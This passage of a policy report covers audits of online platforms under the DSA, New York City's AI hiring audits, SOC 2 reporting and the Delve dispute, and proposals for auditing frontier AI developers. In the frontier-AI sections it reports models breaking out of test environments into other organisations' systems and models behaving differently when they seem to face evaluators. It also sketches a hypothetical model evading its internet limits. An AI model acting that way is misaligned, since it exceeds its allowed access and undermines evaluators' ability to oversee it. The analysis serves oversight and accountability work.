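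The law allows an auditor to withhold an opinion and explain why, as the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* confirms, but whether an open investigation is a good enough reason is disputed. Accountants say that their exposure to lawsuits makes them more careful, but here it may have led them to withhold opinions on the platforms that most worried the regulator.

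FTI, which doesn't follow the coalition's guidance, was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed its recommender systems or its policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X treated that policy only as a safeguard, although it could also create risk. FTI reached these conclusions without the quality rules that accountants cite in their favour, and it says it has no single quality-management system across the firm.

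X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition, for the second round of audits. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. AliExpress was the only other platform to change auditors.

The independence terms did nothing to stop a company from replacing a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. They restrict what else the auditor sells, but the threat to independence came from X's power to choose its auditor. Changing auditors is legal and can be healthy, and X may have had other reasons for doing so.

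### When the Commission examined the same duties

FTI was more lenient about X's advertising archive. Large platforms must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they have shown. In August 2024, FTI concluded that X complied with this duty and that the archive held the required information. It noted that X's approach might be impractical for users and suggested better search functions.

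In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned the archive. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the archive insufficiently transparent and unreliable to access. An American congressional committee published the decision in January 2026. The decision's contents page lists a claim about the independent audit's conclusions among X's arguments (European Commission, 2026), but the audit did not protect X from the fine.

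FTI and the Commission seem to have seen some of the same problems. FTI treated poor search as something to improve, while the Commission thought an archive that researchers couldn't use in practice failed its purpose. FTI's verdict of "complies" does not show this difference on its own.

Zornetta describes a second contradiction, over researchers' access to public data. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and judged X compliant, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the final decision drew on X's internal documents and on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and other experts. For the first five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.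 Only three employees worked on the requests, all part-time.

In 2024, KPMG withheld its opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress. In July 2026, the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from unsafe and counterfeit goods, the largest DSA fine so far, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Ernicke reports in *Digital Services Act* that the company had judged the scale of illegal listings using a single measure that captured only part of its moderation work. An auditor could have pointed out that weakness without predicting how the Commission would rule.

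These cases don't give an error rate for DSA audits, because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, so its decisions will tend to expose audits that were too generous. It still relies on auditors. When it accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access, it required an independent external audit of the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*.

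### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires something closer to a test of an algorithm's results. An employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't be employed by the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in either. The auditor needs no licence. The definition doesn't specifically bar a consultancy from selling the employer unrelated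 advice.

The main result is the impact ratio. Suppose the lender uses software to shortlist applicants for customer service jobs, and it selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Women were selected at 0.6 times the rate for men. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which here means a selection rate for women below 40%. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the lender could publish its result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

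A published ratio gives job applicants specific information about the software, which most DSA conclusions don't. But the ratio can mislead when few people were assessed. If the software had assessed only ten women and ten men, it would have shortlisted three women and five men, and shortlisting two more women would have made the ratio 1. An auditor may also pool data from several employers, so a good average can hide a bad result at one of them. And the ratio is based on everyone who applied, whether or not they were qualified.

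Few employers published anything in the law's early months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio could publish nothing, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an employer that used no such tool.

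The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, struggled with the same problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

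The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law was still in force in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), who also describe a newer approach in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell people that they use it. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how these tools affect employees, which the bias audits were not designed to measure.

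### Reports and certificates for AI companies

Companies that sell AI to other businesses mostly rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which they usually obtain because customers ask for them. If a lender buys its chatbot from a start-up with a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report, that report covers the start-up's controls but probably not how often the chatbot gives applicants wrong information about interest rates.

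The current criteria apply to information systems in general, and there is no separate set for AI. A company can add "processing integrity", which covers whether its system processes data completely and accurately. The accountant judges this against the company's own objectives, so if a company promises only that its chatbot will reply to every question, a false reply can satisfy the test. The AICPA's proposed update of the criteria is still open for comment.

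ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI, but a certificate covers how the start-up manages its AI, not how often the chatbot is wrong. The start-up decides which of the standard's listed controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

Outsiders also learn little about companies that struggled. A certification body reports faults to the company, which can correct them before it receives the certificate, and customers see only the certificate. This is a reasonable way to improve management, but the certificate doesn't show whether a company made two small corrections or rebuilt its whole programme.

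In March 2026 a dispute arose over whether some SOC 2 reports reflected any real testing. It concerned Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing compliance reports. In *Delve*, an anonymous post based on the work of several people who had dealt with the company, DeepDelver described its product as mostly templates that customers adopted and signed. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the post accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing.

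The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance, and that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering several standards. Captain Compliance also sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's customers included AI companies such as Lovable and 11x, which said they were moving to other suppliers.

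Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to misleading claims* says that Delve collects information and helps customers meet requirements but issues no compliance reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports. Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since two start-ups that use the same cloud provider will have many of the same controls. Identical test results would be much stronger evidence, especially if someone wrote them before the tests. Delve itself says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This may be harmless, because the company supplies the description of its system in any SOC 2 report, but the draft shouldn't include the auditor's results.

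The lender could ask the start-up's auditor which software changes it sampled and what exceptions it found. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises buyers on how to tell tailored SOC 2 audits from templated ones, though KPMG sells tailored audits, which cost more.

### What made faults easier to find

Specific criteria seem to have made auditors much more likely to reach negative conclusions. In the same round of DSA audits, 43% of conclusions on notifying people who report content were negative, compared with 5% on assessing systemic risk. An auditor can check whether a notice arrived and mentioned the right to challenge the decision, but has no agreed way to judge whether a platform has assessed risks to elections thoroughly enough. Platforms may also have been better at assessing risk than at sending notices, but the AliExpress fine makes the 5% figure hard to trust.

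A regulator can supply the missing criteria. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

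Access to evidence mattered too. FTI reported that it could collect less evidence because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged. The Commission could examine more of X's records, and it also heard from the researchers X had turned away. An auditor could also interview such researchers without new legal powers.

Publishing audit reports allowed other people to check the auditors. Albert could see that X had changed auditors, and what disappeared when it did, because both reports were public. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a reason to see them, so nobody could compare hundreds of Delve customers' reports until they leaked. But publication doesn't make a company fix anything, as X and Pornhub have shown.

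Private audits need a regulator with the power and skill to check them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. New York's regulator could also impose penalties, but it missed most of the potential violations in the sample it reviewed. For SOC 2 work, the routine check is a review by another accounting firm, and no public authority regularly compares the reports with the systems they describe.

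According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to hire an auditor under Article 37. OpenAI will supply the audit's benchmarks unless the Commission first explains what counts as an adequate assessment of a chatbot's systemic risks. If the Commission opens an investigation, an auditor that follows the coalition's guidance may decline to give a conclusion.

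## Who should audit frontier AI developers

EU law requires OpenAI to have an auditor for ChatGPT. In the White House Accord, OpenAI and five other companies also promised the US government that they would hire auditors for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Auditing these models will be harder than auditing the hypothetical lender's scoring model, because a frontier model might help someone make a weapon or might break into another company's computers by itself. The six companies must choose their auditors by 31 December 2026, and the Accord puts almost no limits on whom they can choose.

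### The White House Accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems
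- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives everyone's reports

The promise about hacking followed several incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

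The Accord resembles the way public companies control their financial reporting. Managers run the controls, an internal audit team checks them, an outside auditor gives an opinion and independent directors oversee the process. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts those directors in charge of hiring the auditor and bars the auditor from designing the financial systems it will check. The Accord requires an independent auditor without defining independence, so a consultancy could design a developer's controls and then audit them, and the developer could still call it independent. The Accord also has no rules on who picks the auditor, who can dismiss it or whether it may publish its findings. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that this leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

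The auditor's task is also narrow. Suppose a developer's policy is to test each new model for hacking ability for two days, when a thorough test would take two weeks. An auditor could still truthfully report that this control operates as intended.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Some signatories also consider it incomplete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and the Accord's text leaves room for later laws.

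The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, chairs the task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the agreement as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

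| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

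The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the audits. An auditor hired in December could help write those standards, but would then be judging the developer by rules that the auditor had helped write. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

### Evaluators who already work inside the companies

Because the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI could try to meet the deadline with outsiders they have already brought in.

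In a 12 September essay urging the industry to slow down, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, partly to confirm that any slowdown was real. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish and about as much access as the company's own risk teams.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

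OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each publishes independently but works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see when a paragraph has been blacked out but not when an assessor never examined a particular model.

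Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, its customers or the government will act on them.

Working inside a company also makes an evaluator easier to win over. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to question can't get anything done, so working closely with staff could also make METR's work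 useful.

Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the redactions. Amodei has written that Anthropic could remove proprietary information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. However, a damaging finding will often contain proprietary information. If Anthropic alone decides what counts as proprietary, outsiders have to trust it. An independent person could review the redactions without publishing any secrets.

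The models may also react to the evaluators. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a model could easily mistake an embedded evaluator for an employee. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that of newer models doesn't, which makes the problem harder to detect.

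### The other candidates

The companies could also hire an accounting firm or a security assessor, or ask a public body to do the work. The table compares all three with technical evaluators such as METR.

| Candidate | Main strength | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Testing whether controls worked | The developer | Usually limited by the contract | Consulting and alliances with developers |
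| Security assessors, such as Schellman and A-LIGN | Testing security controls | The developer | Usually limited by the contract | The need for repeat business |
| Technical evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Finding dangerous abilities and behaviour | Donors or the developer, depending on the evaluator | Set by agreement with each developer | The need for continued access |
| Public bodies | Legal powers, where they have them | Taxpayers | Set by law | Political pressure |

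Accountants are well suited to answering the Accord's question about controls, but less so to deciding whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They also have more business ties to the developers than the other candidates. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC have all announced deals with Anthropic, and EY audits the accounts of Google's parent company and Meta. EY also advises boards on how to respond to the Accord (Duggan and colleagues), so it would need to withhold that advice from any developer it audited.

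Security assessors have fewer of these alliances, and accredited certification bodies can't sell management system consulting to anyone. Most of their experience is in information security, which covers model theft better than it covers how a model behaves.

Technical evaluators know most about how frontier models behave, but they are not licensed or inspected as accountants are. A developer can also stop an evaluator's work by withdrawing access, even if the evaluator takes no money from it. Recruitment is also a problem. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and few people have the necessary skills.

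A public body wouldn't depend on developers for fees, and a law could give it power to demand evidence. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and politicians might influence it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and that it is very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex.

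A team drawn from several of these groups would probably do better than any one of them. METR could test the model while an accounting firm checked whether managers had acted on the previous results. One would have to take responsibility for the whole report, because otherwise each could assume that the other had covered a gap.

### Assessors who want stricter rules

Some firms that want this work are asking for rules about who can do it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise under the Accord with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent checks on the quality of their work. A-LIGN made a similar case in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from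 being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, so requiring accreditation would keep out some cheaper rivals and perhaps nonprofits such as METR. Desai discloses that Schellman sells these services, and she accepts that the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals.

Accounting firms have a commercial interest in the rules for AI audits, but their concerns about quality may still be valid. The dispute over Delve's SOC 2 reports suggests that low prices can cast doubt on an audit's quality. But a regulator should be wary of rules that reward credentials the firms already hold. It could instead give every applicant, whether Schellman, METR or KPMG, a model with known faults and license those that find enough of them.

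### What an audit could conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier AI developers. It calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only staff use, and to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

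| Level | Evidence | What the auditor might conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of outside testing, with some documents and interviews | "We found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Gaps between written policy and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with deeper access, internal records and interviews across the company | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
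| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access | The company has trained no large model in secret | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | The company kept to its limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they published the plan in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

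The Accord's auditor has to assess whether controls operate as intended, which requires at least AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's account and can't reliably detect a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. But the Accord doesn't stop a developer from buying three weeks of outside testing and reporting that it has an auditor.

METR's access to Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since its staff can see much of what Anthropic's employees see. Whether it reaches that level depends on how much of the company six people can check.

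Under the plan, auditors would also keep assurance strictly separate from consulting, and lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the developer. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. An auditor shouldn't depend on one client for a large share of its revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay below that, because there are so few frontier developers.

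They are probably right. A specialist that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and did nothing else, would earn about 17% of its revenue from each. If it audited only two, it would earn half from each. For KPMG, a $1 million audit would be about 0.0025% of global revenue. A limit on revenue dependence therefore favours the Big Four, while a strict limit on consulting and alliances favours specialists. A regulator that applied both strictly might find that nobody qualified. It could allow specialists a higher limit on revenue dependence and pay them from a common fund, so that no developer could cut off their income.

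Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit, and AAL-3 requires payment from another source. This fits the Gujarat trial, where a system that included central payment made pollution auditors more honest. But none of the Accord's deadlines cover payment.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company helped write the plan, and all four organizations could get more work if developers adopted it. However, some of its proposals would restrict that work, and a body like the PCAOB would inspect auditors and take away their accreditation if they did the job badly.

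### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would require frontier audits. It has two kinds of audit, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need access to experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. This part of the bill doesn't explicitly mention consulting, and it is unclear whether a joint product such as KPMG's with Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

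A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and would report at least every six months. Cost would not be an obstacle for companies this large, because their AI spending would average at least $3.3 billion a year and a $1 million audit would be about 0.03% of that.

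The verifier's main criterion is vague. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Two verifiers might agree that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident and still disagree about whether its benefits justified the risk. The Commerce Department would have to write more precise rules.

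To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. A strict reading could exclude any firm that sells a developer's models, including several of the Big Four. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. Accountants are trusted partly because they can be sued for negligence, and that reason would mostly no longer apply. Instead, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. It could keep the licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, so it would have a good reason to report any problems it found.

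The bill faces strong opposition. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation and that Trump continued to oppose it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Duball reports that state lawmakers have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

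### When a developer disputes a finding

Desai suggests that a useful test of any audit system is what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding or pushes to narrow the scope. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next month, and its staff already use an internal version. An assessor finds that the internal version sometimes gets around the limits on its internet access. The developer says the tests were unrealistic and asks the assessor to report only on the version that customers will use.

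| System | Who could publish the finding? | Could the developer dismiss the assessor? | Who could compel a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Depends on the contract | Yes | The developer's board |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with narrow redactions | Probably, since the arrangement is voluntary | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI's assessors | The assessor, if the finding is within its agreed scope | Probably, for the same reason | OpenAI's board |
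| *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-2 | The auditor or the developer, at least in summary | Yes, but standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor | Nobody outside the company, unless a law or contract required the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer, which must publish a redacted report | Yes, at least before the next audit | A court, if the developer broke its own framework |
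| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, which must publish a redacted report; the Commerce Department gets the full one | Yes, unless the department's rules prevent it | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |

Under the Accord, the assessor should report to the board committee, whose job is to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the directors side with management, the matter could end there. The developer could replace the assessor, as X did after FTI criticised its risk assessments, and outsiders might never learn why.

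METR would be in a stronger position at Anthropic because it could publish the finding even if Anthropic disagreed. At OpenAI, the assessor could publish only if the agreed scope already included the internal version, and publication might be delayed past the release date. Having four assessors helps because another might find the same fault, but only if its scope also covers that model.

Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor change the audit's scope as problems emerged, and would treat a developer's unjustified refusal of access as a reason for a worse conclusion. The developer could correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusion. It could lose customers or insurance after a bad report, but could still release the model.

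The licensed verifier would have the most power to resist pressure from the developer. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers models that only staff use, so the developer couldn't lawfully ask the verifier to leave out an internal model. The verifier would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any material limits on its work. If the developer removed too much from the public version of the report, the department could review the redactions.

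The developer might also be right that the tests were unrealistic. The department could order a second assessment to try to reproduce the finding, which would be fairer than letting either side judge its own case. None of the voluntary arrangements guarantees a second assessment.

Even the licensed verifier couldn't always make the developer fix the problem. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would then say whether the plan was good enough. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as denying access or failing to respond, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. If the danger was serious but not imminent, the developer could reject the advice and release the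 model on schedule, unless the department's rules made the fix compulsory.
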